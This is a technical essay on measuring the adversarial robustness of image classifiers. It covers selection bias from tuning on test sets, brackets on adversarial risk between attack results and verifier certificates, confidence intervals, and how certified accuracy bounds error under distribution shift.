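In a controlled experiment with 7,200 CIFAR-10 networks, tuning on the test set raised ordinary accuracy by about 0.1 points, far less than the worst-case theory of adaptive reuse allows. The evidence for certified accuracy is weaker. Networks tuned on test images scored better than those tuned on separate validation images, but the second group probably also trained on fewer images.

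### Where selection enters

Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, offer the most room for selection. For MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues searched over 14 of them, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the strength of the training attack. They report that Mao and colleagues' grid search needed up to 250 evaluations on some benchmarks. Both groups used the test images to choose their hyperparameters.

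It is easy to tune on the test set without noticing. Kaulen and colleagues ran their experiments with *CTRAIN*, RWTH Aachen University's open-source library for certified training. One CTRAIN tutorial uses the test images as validation data for its search, then scores the chosen network on the same images. The tutorial tries only three configurations, so the bias is trivial, but a reader who copies the code and tries 300 has tuned on the test set.

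Researchers also choose the epoch, or pass through the training images, after which to stop training. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, tests the network after every epoch on the images that most papers use as the test set, and keeps the best version. Versions from neighbouring epochs agree on nearly every image, so the gain from luck is small. If 50 late versions disagree with each other on 200 of 10,000 images, the bound √(d ln T/n) from the previous section gives 0.3 points. Choosing among random seeds adds more, because different seeds give networks that disagree more often.

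Smoothing also requires choosing a noise level, σ. For each radius, Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists the best score from any noise level. Luck plays little part in this selection. No certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, so only the classifier with σ = 1.00 can score above zero at radii 2.0 and 3.0. But the table can mislead, because scores at different radii can come from different classifiers. No single classifier achieved both the 49% at radius 0.5 and the 12% at radius 3.0. The one that scored 12% at radius 3.0 scored only 38% at radius 0.5, and the one that scored 49% certified nothing at radius 1.0. Anyone deploying a smoothed classifier has to pick one noise level, so they need that classifier's certified accuracy at every radius.

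### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. It ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, on public test sets such as the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported more than 120 evaluations in their 2021 paper on the leaderboard. By 2024, the top CIFAR-10 entry at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 scored about 74%.

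The scores involve no certificates, and the rules exclude classifiers whose outputs are random, which rules out randomized smoothing.

For a score of 74% on 10,000 images, the ordinary 95% interval extends 0.9 points either way. Correcting for 120 entries would widen this to about 1.5 points either way, but the correction would be valid only if the participants had fixed all 120 networks without looking at the test set. The images and attacks are public, so participants can run the evaluation themselves as often as they like and submit only their best network. People have therefore tried at least as many networks as there are entries, but the total is unknown.

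### Tuning certified networks on validation images

In their main study, Kaulen and colleagues tried 100 configurations in each search. They chose the first ten at random and the other 90 using a statistical model of the earlier test scores. They call tuning on the test set "clearly problematic" and say they did it to keep their results comparable with other papers.

They then repeated the searches for CIFAR-10, using a random 20% of the training images as a validation set. They ran the branch-and-bound verifier on the resulting networks with the same time limit and compared the two sets of trade-off curves on the test images. At radius 2/255, every validation-tuned network fell below the curve from test-set tuning, for all four methods. At radius 8/255, almost all of them did. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance".

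The result establishes the direction of the effect. If the gap were much smaller than the usual difference between one search and the next, a few of the validation-tuned networks would have come out ahead by luck. The size of the effect is less clear, because Kaulen and colleagues show the gap only in plots, without a figure, and one curve can lie entirely above another whether the gap is a tenth of a point or three points.

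The cause is also uncertain. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and setting aside 20% for validation leaves 40,000. Researchers often retrain the chosen configuration on all 50,000 before the final test, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say that they did. RWTH Aachen University's example code for the same procedure doesn't retrain. It tunes on the validation images, loads the saved network with the highest certified accuracy and scores it on the test set. If the experiment followed the same steps, the validation-tuned networks were trained on a fifth fewer images than the networks they were compared with, and would probably have scored lower even if selection on the test set had no effect.

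A rough calculation suggests that the missing training images could matter as much as the selection. For 300 certified networks that disagree as often as Mao and colleagues' six did, the bound on selection bias is about 0.9 points, ignoring the adaptive search. The effect of less data depends on how quickly errors fall as the training set grows. If certified risk is proportional to the number of training images raised to the power −0.2, an exponent chosen only for illustration, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 40,000 raises the risk from 35.5% to 37.1%. Certified accuracy then falls by 1.6 points, or by 0.8 points with an exponent of −0.1.

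The two effects could be separated without new training, because the validation experiment already produced 300 networks per method, all trained on the same reduced data. Someone with the saved networks could score all of them on the test images with the fast verifiers, pick one set by test score and another by validation score, and run the slow verifier on both. Any remaining gap would come from selection. Until someone does this, it is fair to call the published scores "inflated", but the experiment cannot show that they are "substantially" inflated.

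This kind of inflation is also too small to explain Kaulen and colleagues' largest improvements on earlier papers. For example, the result for SABR on Tiny ImageNet rose from 20.96% to 28.86%, and Mao and colleagues had tuned the earlier result on the test set too. The improvement for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, from 64.41% to 64.54%, is small enough to be due to chance.

### 36,000 ordinary models

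In each run of their experiment, Fregonara and colleagues drew new training, validation and test sets from one pool of data and trained 30 networks with random hyperparameters and seeds. Both rules chose from these same 30 networks, one taking the network with the best validation score and the other the network with the best test score. The gap is the difference between the two networks' test scores. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 networks in total. The benchmarks were two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D (a small artificial dataset modelled on the MNIST handwritten digits), and three language tasks, CoLA, MRPC and RTE.

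The gap is a good estimate of the inflation because the validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover data. Neither is better for finding good networks, so the two chosen networks have the same true accuracy on average. Since the validation-tuned network's test score is unbiased, the average gap is due entirely to luck in the test-tuned network's test score.

The next table averages their results over the eight architectures. The column for independent errors is calculated from the binomial formula and gives the average excess of the best of 30 equally accurate networks whose errors are unrelated.

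| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Measured gap, in points | Gap with independent errors | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 26% |

Fregonara and colleagues found that the average gap between the two rules was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in their main comparison. With the two remaining language tasks included, it was smaller in 35 of 40. The gap was statistically significant for every architecture on every benchmark, but this carries little information because the gap cannot be negative. The test-tuned network is by definition the one with the highest test score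 of the 30.

The gap is often zero because both rules pick the same network. On CIFAR-10, 48% of runs had no gap, nearly all for this reason. When Fregonara and colleagues ran a larger search on one MNIST-1D architecture, with 100 trials and 10,000 test examples, the share of runs without a gap only fell from 57% to 53%. Networks trained directly on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 100% accuracy, so much larger inflation was possible in principle. Random search produced at most 2.4% of the possible inflation.

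A bias can look more harmless than it is when compared with run-to-run variation. On CIFAR-10, most of the variation comes from the sampling of test images. For the most accurate architecture, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.20 points, and the measured standard deviation was 0.21. A bias adds to this random error. If a score is too high by half a standard error, about the CIFAR-10 average, the usual 95% interval contains the true value roughly 92% of the time. If the bias is as large as the standard error, as on MRPC, coverage falls to about 83%.

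Test-set tuning hardly affected the ranking of the architectures. The ranking was the same under both rules on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, and on MRPC and CoLA one pair of adjacent architectures with almost equal scores swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-set tuning does little damage to rankings if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

Tuning on the test set can change how models rank if only some developers do it. One study's CIFAR-10 results include a ResNet with 93.61% accuracy and a VGG network with 93.58%, both tuned on validation data. When tuned on the test set, the VGG network scores 93.71%, which is higher than the ResNet's validation-tuned score. Papers on certified training are closer to this case of uneven tuning, since most of them don't say how they tuned or how many configurations they tried.

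### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect. They may not disagree on its size either, since Kaulen and colleagues do not state one. Several differences between the experiments could still make the inflation larger for certified networks.

The difference in training data may be the most important, because it could add a loss unrelated to selection to Kaulen and colleagues' gap. Certified accuracy is also a noisier score. Near 64% on 10,000 images, its standard error is 0.48 points, about twice that of an ordinary accuracy near 94%. Kaulen and colleagues tried ten times as many configurations, which raises the expected contribution of luck to the winning score by another 40%. They also used earlier results to choose later configurations, whereas Fregonara and colleagues used random search and acknowledge that an adaptive search could overfit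 more. Finally, a trade-off curve has about ten winners instead of one, and luck may have raised each winner's clean accuracy, certified accuracy or both.

On the five benchmarks, the measured gaps were between a quarter and a half of what equally good networks with independent errors would produce. For 300 networks with certified accuracy near 64%, independent errors would produce a gap of about 1.4 points. If the same fraction applies, tuning on the test set inflates the best certified score by roughly 0.35 to 0.7 points. This estimate extrapolates from ordinary accuracy and random search, and a guided search could produce more inflation. Inflation of this size would be about as large as many of the differences between recent methods on CIFAR-10, but much smaller than the improvements that Kaulen and colleagues got from tuning older methods properly.

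### Fresh test sets and duplicated images

A more direct test of overfitting is to collect new images and see whether scores fall. Fregonara and colleagues recount that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and for ImageNet in 2019, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images. The models kept almost the same ranking, and later work attributes most of the drop to a distribution shift (the new images differ slightly from the old ones and are harder to classify) rather than to overfitting from years of reuse.

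Fregonara and colleagues' own networks support this reading. They retested the networks they had selected on CIFAR-10.1, a 2,000-image replication of CIFAR-10. The validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16%, nearly eight points less than on the original images, although their hyperparameters had been chosen without test scores. The test-tuned networks averaged 86.12%, so their small lead had disappeared. The most accurate architecture also lost less than the least accurate one (6.6 points against 8.5). If overfitting to the test set had caused the drop, one would expect the most accurate architectures to have lost the most.

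In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) looked for overfitting without collecting new images, which avoids distribution shift. They perturbed the test images to create adversarial examples, then weighted these to calculate a second estimate of the error rate. If the classifier does not depend on the test set, this estimate and the ordinary test error have the same expected value, so a large difference between them is evidence of overfitting. The method correctly detected ImageNet classifiers' overfitting to the training images and found no overfitting to the test images. Because the method can miss a small bias, test accuracy could still be inflated by a few tenths of a point.

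All of this evidence concerns ordinary accuracy. Running a verifier on CIFAR-10.1 would take little compute, but the set is too small to detect an inflation of half a point. With 2,000 images and a score near 64%, the 95% interval is ±2.1 points, and the distribution shift would probably move the score by more than that. The test could still show whether certified networks keep the same ranking on new images.

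Kaulen and colleagues partially replicated earlier results in another way, using the same test images but new training runs. To check their software, they retrained configurations from earlier papers and scored them with a fast verifier. In four of the comparisons, the original and retrained networks were scored with the same kind of verification. Certified accuracy fell in three of these, by 1.3, 1.3 and 2.3 points, and rose by 0.4 points in the fourth. They call the differences negligible, but the three falls are larger than many published gaps between methods. The original papers may have reported lucky training runs. The new software may also differ from the old in ways that affect the results. In the case with the largest fall, clean accuracy rose by a point, so the network had partly moved along the trade-off curve between clean and certified accuracy.

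Duplicated images are a separate problem, which validation tuning doesn't solve. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images (330 of 10,000) have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training images. A network may do better on these images than on new ones. If a verifier certifies 6,400 test images, including all 330 duplicates, removing the duplicates lowers the certified score only from 64.0% to 62.8%. The real effect is probably well below 1.2 points, because certified training leaves many training images uncertified. An evaluator with a list of the duplicates and the result for each image can calculate the exact figure without rerunning the verifier.

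### What to disclose, and what a score then supports

An evaluator who publishes a score should report every choice that depended on the test images, including the stopping epoch, the seed and the noise level. They should also say how many alternatives they tried and whether they used earlier test scores to make later choices. If they used a validation set, they should state how many images the final network trained on. Finally, they should address duplicate images and give the result for each image.

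How the result can be worded depends on these answers. Suppose a verifier certifies 6,454 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the score that Kaulen and colleagues list for one MTL-IBP network. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the test images are a random sample.

| How the evaluator chose the network | What the score supports |
|---|---|
| On validation images, with one final test | Population certified accuracy is between 63.6% and 65.5% |
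| By test score, from 300 networks fixed in advance | Population certified accuracy is between 62.7% and 66.3% |
| By a search that used earlier test scores, or in an unknown way | The verifier certified 64.5% of these 10,000 images |

Kaulen and colleagues' network belongs in the last row. The statement there is still useful, because it is exactly true of a public set of images if the certificates are sound, and anyone can check it. It doesn't support "the network is certifiably robust on 64.5% of images", which sounds like a claim about new images. An evaluator who wants to address new images could say that the figure for them is probably lower, perhaps by about half a point, as long as they present this as a judgement and not as a confidence limit.

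The top RobustBench entry classified about 74% of the public test images correctly under a fixed set of attacks. This is the highest score on the leaderboard, but calling the entry the most robust classifier would be accurate only if its lead were larger than the error from sampling and selection. Even then, a stronger attack could reverse the order.

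## Bracketing the true adversarial risk between attacks and proofs

If an attack leaves 74% of test images correctly classified, as with the top RobustBench entry, the adversarial risk on the test set is at least 26%. It could be much higher, because the attack may have missed harmful perturbations. If a sound verifier also certified 64% of the images, the risk could be at most 36%, so the true risk on the test set would lie between 26% and 36%.

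### Why the order always holds

For a single test input, define three quantities, each equal to 0 or 1:

- B = 1 if the classifier mislabels the input, or if the attack finds a perturbation within radius r that makes it do so.
- V = 1 if the classifier mislabels the input, or if any such perturbation exists.
- C = 1 if the classifier mislabels the input, or if the verifier issues no certificate at radius r.

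If B = 1, the classifier is wrong on the original input or on the perturbation that the attack found, so V = 1. If C = 0, the label is right and a sound verifier has proved that no perturbation within the radius changes it, so V = 0. Therefore B ≤ V ≤ C for every input. Averaging over the test inputs preserves the order:

risk found by the attack ≤ adversarial risk ≤ certified risk.

Taking expectations over the sampling distribution gives the same order for the population.

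The difference C − B equals 1 exactly when the input is undecided (correctly labelled, but neither broken nor certified), so the width of the bracket is the share of undecided inputs. In the ten-input example at the start, three inputs were undecided, so the bracket was 30 percentage points wide, from 20% to 50%. The true risk was 30%.

The proof requires the attack and the verifier to use the same network and perturbation set. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) allow only perturbed images whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An attack without this limit can report perturbations that no real image could contain, which makes the lower end too high. A verifier without it still issues valid certificates, though perhaps fewer. False certificates, however, can make the upper end too low.

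### Sorting the inputs, cheapest step first

An evaluator can sort the test inputs into broken, certified and undecided in four steps, applying each step only to the inputs still undecided.

1. Run the classifier on the unperturbed inputs. Every misclassified input counts as broken.
2. Attack the others. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. An input survives only if all four attacks fail.
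3. Calculate a cheap sound bound, such as interval bounds or CROWN.
4. Run a complete verifier with a time limit. It can certify the input, find a harmful perturbation or run out of time.

Steps 2 and 3 give the same result in either order, because no input can be both broken and certified if the verifier is sound. Calculating interval bounds first can be faster, since they need only about two passes through the network, fewer than a PGD attack with many steps. Attacking the certified inputs as well takes more time, but it also provides the check on the verifier described earlier.

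An input stays undecided if the complete verifier times out on it. It counts as uncertified at the upper end of the bracket and as unbroken at the lower end. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the user can settle more inputs by extending the time limit.

Leaving out timeouts makes the risk estimate look more precise than it is. On one network for classifying handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found harmful perturbations or ordinary errors for 421 of 10,000 images, and their verifier timed out on another 300. Dropping those 300 gives a risk of 4.3%, but the true figure could be from 4.2% to 7.2%.

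### A bracket that closed

Tjeng and colleagues turned verification into a mixed-integer program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(x, 0) and x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. They describe it with a switch a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

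The constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal x when a = 1. A solver then looks for a perturbed image on which some wrong label scores higher than the right one. Any such image is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate.

For a small network with certified training, tested on handwritten digits at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, this determined for every test image whether any allowed perturbation caused an error. The network's ordinary error was 1.89%. PGD had shown that the adversarial risk on the test set was at least 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates had shown that it was at most 5.82%. The exact value was 4.38%, or 438 images. Only sampling error then remains, so the 95% interval for the population risk is about 4.0% to 4.8%.

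The bracket closed for five of the eleven networks tested. With the solver limited to 1,200 seconds per image, it was less than 0.4 points wide for two CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, but much wider for some others. The table compares three digit classifiers at radius 0.1. An unstable neuron is one whose input could be positive or negative within the perturbation set, so the solver needs a switch for it.

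| Network | Average unstable neurons | Average time per image | Bracket for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 121 of 4,804 | 3.5 seconds | 4.38% exactly |
| Same architecture, trained on attacked images | 546 of 4,804 | 136 seconds | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Fully connected, certified training for another verifier | 298 of 500 | 312 seconds | 14.36% to 30.81% |

The first two networks have the same number of neurons, yet verification took nearly forty times as long for the second. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check. The solver could also rule out fewer wrong labels in advance for the second network, about three of the nine, compared with six or seven for the first.

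Combining the results of two verifiers can narrow the third bracket without more computation. The verifier that the network was trained for certified 372 of the images on which the mixed-integer solver timed out. If both verifiers are sound, a certificate from either is enough, and the upper end of the bracket falls from 30.81% to 27.09%.

### A bracket that cheap bounds leave open

A more recent CIFAR-10 network shows how wide the bracket can be before complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained an MTL-IBP network using the settings published by De Palma and colleagues, and tested it at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. They do not name the attack where they report its result, but it was probably PGD, the attack in their software library.

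| Step | Images settled | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1,996 misclassified | 8,004 |
| Attack | 1,128 broken | 6,876 |
| CROWN | 5,009 certified | 1,867 |

Accuracy under attack was 68.76% and certified accuracy was 50.09%, so the adversarial risk on the test set lies between 31.2% and 49.9%. The 1,867 undecided images make the bracket 18.7 points wide.

This bracket is too wide to compare training methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that a network trained with interval bounds alone had 57.50% accuracy under attack and 53.21% certified accuracy, so its risk is between 42.5% and 46.8%. That range lies entirely inside the MTL-IBP bracket. On the certified scores that take little compute, the interval-bound network looks about three points better. But complete verification gave De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network a certified accuracy of 63.24%, which is higher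 than the interval-bound network's accuracy under attack, so the low-compute scores probably rank the two networks in the wrong order.

### How far complete verification narrows the gap

Mao and colleagues scored six CIFAR-10 networks at the same radius with a branch-and-bound verifier and with two bounds that take little compute. One of these bounds, CROWN-IBP, is also a training method. TAPS trains the first part of the network with interval bounds and the rest with an attack, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. The table gives the share of test images left undecided after each level of verification, calculated from their scores.

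| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Undecided after interval bounds | Undecided after CROWN-IBP | Undecided after branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 67.69% | 67.07% | 44.38% | 3.28% |
| STAPS | 66.09% | 65.37% | 35.17% | 1.88% |
| SABR | 65.56% | 53.44% | 20.77% | 1.95% |
| TAPS | 62.62% | 34.40% | 12.48% | 1.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.28% | 7.36% | 2.42% | 0.17% |
| Interval bounds | 56.10% | 1.88% | 1.53% | 0.11% |

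For the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds alone put the risk between 32.3% and 99.4%, and branch-and-bound lowers the upper end to 35.6%. In all six networks, the branch-and-bound verifier certified about 90% or more of the images that CROWN-IBP had left undecided, so the true risk is much closer to the attack's figure than to CROWN-IBP's. This is partly because the attack was unusually strong, as it included the verifier's own search for harmful perturbations. A weaker attack would have left more vulnerable images among the undecided ones.

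This narrowing takes a lot of computing time. The totals of 1,311 and 208 hours mentioned earlier covered about ten MTL-IBP networks at this radius, so each network took about 131 hours on average with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and about 21 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The shorter limit therefore reduced computing time by a factor of 6.3, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold.

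The running times also limit how many images could have timed out. At 21 hours per network, the verifier spent an average of 7.5 seconds per image, so at most 7.5% of images can have reached the 100-second limit. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds could have changed the result only for those images. It added about 110 hours per network, and each image that timed out at the new limit used 900 seconds of that, so on average at most about 440 images per network timed out. If the verifier settled all the others, the final brackets were on average no more than 4.4 points wide.

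### Sampling error at both ends

The bracket from 31.2% to 49.9% applies to the 10,000 test images. For the population, both ends are estimates with sampling error. A simple method is to calculate a one-sided 97.5% lower limit for the risk found by the attack and a one-sided 97.5% upper limit for the certified risk. Each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, so with 95% confidence the interval between them contains both ends of the population bracket. The union bound does not require independence, so this holds even though both limits use the same images.

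For the retrained MTL-IBP network, the standard errors are 0.46 and 0.50 points, and the limits are 30.3% and 50.9%. These limits are calculated as if nobody had used the test images to choose the network. But De Palma and colleagues tuned its settings on the test set, so the upper limit is probably a little too low.

If only the adversarial risk matters, the interval doesn't need to cover the whole bracket, and the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski described a shorter one for such cases in 2004. It works because the true risk cannot be at both ends of a wide bracket. If the attack is perfect, the true risk equals the lower end, and the interval misses it if the interval's lower limit is too high. The upper limit could fall below the true risk only if the certified risk were underestimated by more than 18 points, or about 37 standard errors, which is practically impossible. The same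 reasoning applies if the true risk is at the upper end. Each limit can therefore have the full 5% error probability, which lowers the multiplier for the standard errors from 1.96 to 1.645 and gives an interval of 30.5% to 50.7%.

As the bracket narrows, the true risk can be close to both ends, and the multiplier has to rise again. Imbens and Manski choose the multiplier k that solves

Φ(k + u/s) − Φ(−k) = 1 − δ,

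where u is the undecided share, s is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a wide bracket at 95% confidence, k is 1.645, and for a closed bracket it is 1.96. Mao and colleagues' network trained with interval bounds has an undecided share of only 0.11%, which gives k = 1.86 and an interval from 43.0% to 44.9%.

The gain is small in both cases. For the retrained MTL-IBP network, it shortens a 20.6-point interval by 0.3 points. The wider interval is also easier to explain, because readers can interpret its ends separately, one as a limit on what the attack found and the other as a limit on what the verifier proved.

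### More test images or more verification

The interval from 30.3% to 50.9% is 20.6 points wide. Undecided images account for 18.7 of those points and sampling error for the other 1.9. Testing 40,000 images instead of 10,000 would halve the sampling error and narrow the interval to between 30.8% and 50.4%. With an unlimited number of images, the interval would still be 18.7 points wide.

Complete verification would narrow the bracket much more. On De Palma and colleagues' original network, it raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24%. If the retrained network gained the same 11.9 points, the upper end of the bracket would fall to 38.0%, and the 95% interval would run from 30.3% to 39.0%. The verifier would probably also find some harmful perturbations that the attack missed, which would raise the lower end. Based on the average for similar networks, verification would take about 131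 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input.

An evaluator with less time could run the complete verifier on a random 400 of the 1,867 undecided images and scale up the result. This would take roughly a fifth of the verification time. If the verifier certified 64% of the sample, the share that a gain of 11.9 points implies, the upper confidence limit would be about 39.3% instead of 39.0%.

With 10,000 images and a risk between 30% and 50%, sampling error adds about two points to the interval. Extra verification therefore helps more than extra images when the undecided share is well above two points, and less when it is well below. For the interval-bound network with 11 undecided images, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling.

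### High accuracy under attack without certificates

For some networks, verification hardly lowers the upper limit on the risk. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on attacked images. It kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 2/255, so its risk on the test set is at least 27.6%. The verifier certified none of the ten images they tried, so the upper limit is 100%. Running the same verifier on more images would lower this limit only if it certified some of them.

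An upper limit of 100% is not evidence that the network is vulnerable. Verification is often difficult because the bounds are loose and many neurons are unstable, as with the two digit classifiers that share an architecture. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small ordinary networks. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best guarantee from incomplete verifiers was less than half that distance.

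We can be certain which of two networks is more robust only if their brackets do not overlap. The MTL-IBP network's risk is between 32.3% and 35.6%, and the risk of the network trained on attacked images is between 27.6% and 100%, so either network could be more robust.

On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues' TAPS network had a certified accuracy of 93.95%, while their PGD-trained network had an accuracy under attack of only 93.83%. The TAPS network is therefore more robust on those 10,000 images, and no better attack or verifier could change that. But the margin is only 12 images, which would be significant in a paired test only if the two results differed on at most 37 images, so the ranking may not hold for new images.

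### Are strong attacks close to exact?

Many researchers would object that the upper limit of 100% is a technicality, because a strong attack finds nearly every harmful perturbation and its result can therefore be used in place of the true risk. This can be tested on networks whose exact risk is known. Tjeng and colleagues report both the PGD result and the exact value for five networks that classify digits. The table counts the images that each network labels correctly but would mislabel under some perturbation within the radius.

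| Network | Radius | Vulnerable images | Broken by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 572 | 501 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 43% |

At radius 0.4, PGD gave an adversarial risk of 39.22%, but the exact value was 48.98%. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the radius.

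Attacks have improved since then. On Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds, the accuracy under attack is at most 0.11 points above the true robust accuracy, because the verifier certified all but 11 of the images that survived the attack. The branch-and-bound verifier aided that attack, but Mao and colleagues report that AutoAttack is almost as strong on such networks. So the objection is largely right for networks that are easy to certify.

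An attack's success on networks whose exact adversarial risk is known may not carry over to networks that cannot be certified. Exact values are mostly available for networks on which attacks work unusually well, because the same properties make a network easy to verify and easy to attack. Mao and colleagues took 50 noisy copies of each image and measured how many neurons switched on or off among them. Every switch changes the slope of the loss, which can mislead an attack that follows gradients. On handwritten digits at radius 0.1, about three times as many neurons switched in a network trained on attacked images as in one trained with interval bounds.

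An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports such failures even in ordinary networks not designed to resist attacks. If a network is extremely confident, its loss can round to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 network kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD at radius 4/255, but only 0.10% when the attack targeted the second most likely label, a change that avoids the zero loss.

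Too few steps can have a similar effect. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with an excessive penalty on large weights. It kept 7.11% accuracy after five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%. AutoAttack uses many steps and includes a loss function designed to avoid the zero-loss problem, so it should be less prone to both failures. Even if it succeeded on these networks, that would not show how many perturbations it misses on others.

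For the two CIFAR-10 networks whose brackets overlap, we can calculate what share of the vulnerable images AutoAttack would have to miss to reverse their order. On the network trained on attacked images, AutoAttack broke 1,626 of the correctly labelled images. That network is more robust on the test set than the MTL-IBP network if AutoAttack missed less than about 22% of the vulnerable images, and less robust if it missed more than 33%. PGD missed between 11% and 43% in the five exact cases, but AutoAttack is a stronger attack and was tested here at a much smaller radius. The network trained on attacked images is therefore probably more robust, although only the MTL-IBP network has a proven upper limit on its risk.

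## Which sampling assumptions support a claim about deployment

The brackets in the previous section apply to inputs from the test distribution. Certified accuracy directly supports a claim about deployment only if every deployed input is a fresh draw from that distribution, changed by at most r, and its true label stays the same. The average error rate in use is then at most the population certified risk. Other cases need a correction, and its size is often unknown.

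### The base case

Let X be a draw from the test distribution and X′ the changed version that the system receives. Suppose the classifier mislabels X′. Then either it also mislabels X, or the change from X to X′ altered its prediction. In both cases, X cannot have a correct label and a true certificate at radius r, so X counts toward the certified risk. Every error in use comes from such an X, which gives

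P(error on X′) ≤ 1 − A(r).

The changes can have any cause, including camera noise, compression, or an attack designed with full knowledge of the classifier. But the original photographs must still be random draws, so the bound fails if an attacker also chooses which ones to submit.

The certified radius has to cover all changes to the input combined. If camera noise moves each image by up to 0.2 and the certificates have radius 0.5, they protect against an attacker who adds at most 0.3.

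We can also state the base case as a bound over distributions. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is roughly the smallest s for which we can pair draws from one with draws from the other so that the two draws in each pair are at most s apart. To keep labels fixed, we can set the distance between inputs with different labels to infinity, as Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) do in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. The base case then covers every deployment distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance r of the test distribution.

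The highest error rate over all these distributions equals the adversarial risk. An error on a deployed input means that its partner is misclassified or vulnerable, so the error rate cannot exceed the adversarial risk. Moving every vulnerable input to one of its harmful perturbations reaches that rate and produces a distribution within distance r. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this equality for any loss that takes finitely many values, which includes the error rate, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a version for expected losses.

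An ImageNet classifier from Cohen and colleagues has 49% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, so its certified risk is about 51%. Ignoring sampling error, its error rate can't exceed that on any distribution within distance 0.5 of the test distribution.

### When some inputs move further

Suppose that inputs move by ρ on average, and some move by more than r. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/r of them move further than r. Even if the classifier gets all of those wrong, the base case still applies to the rest, so

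error in use ≤ 1 − A(r) + ρ/r.

With a certified risk of 51%, r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 61%. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) prove this inequality in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* for any adversarial risk and any distribution within a known average distance of the original.

The evaluator can choose the r that gives the lowest bound. A larger radius lowers ρ/r but raises the certified risk. For Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 1.00 and an average movement of 0.2, the bound is above 100% at radius 0.5, 87% at radius 1.0 and 91% at radius 2.0. To allow for this choice, Campi and colleagues add up the error probabilities of the radii they try. An evaluator can also use the band for the whole certified-accuracy curve. Its one-sided margin for 500 images raises the bound at radius 1.0 from 87% to 92.5%.

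Markov's inequality is pessimistic because it ignores how far each input has to move before the classifier can fail. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) instead defines the worst case as the most probability that a limited transport budget can move to misclassified inputs. An evaluator can bound this amount by applying the budget first to the inputs with the smallest certified radii.

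If the ten inputs in the opening example are the whole population and the average movement is 0.2, the total movement is 2. Input 10 is already wrong. Moving inputs 9 and 8 past their certified radii uses 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move 36% of the probability at input 7, whose radius is 1.1. The error rate is therefore at most 33.6%. The best bound from Markov's inequality is 38.6%, at radius 0.7.

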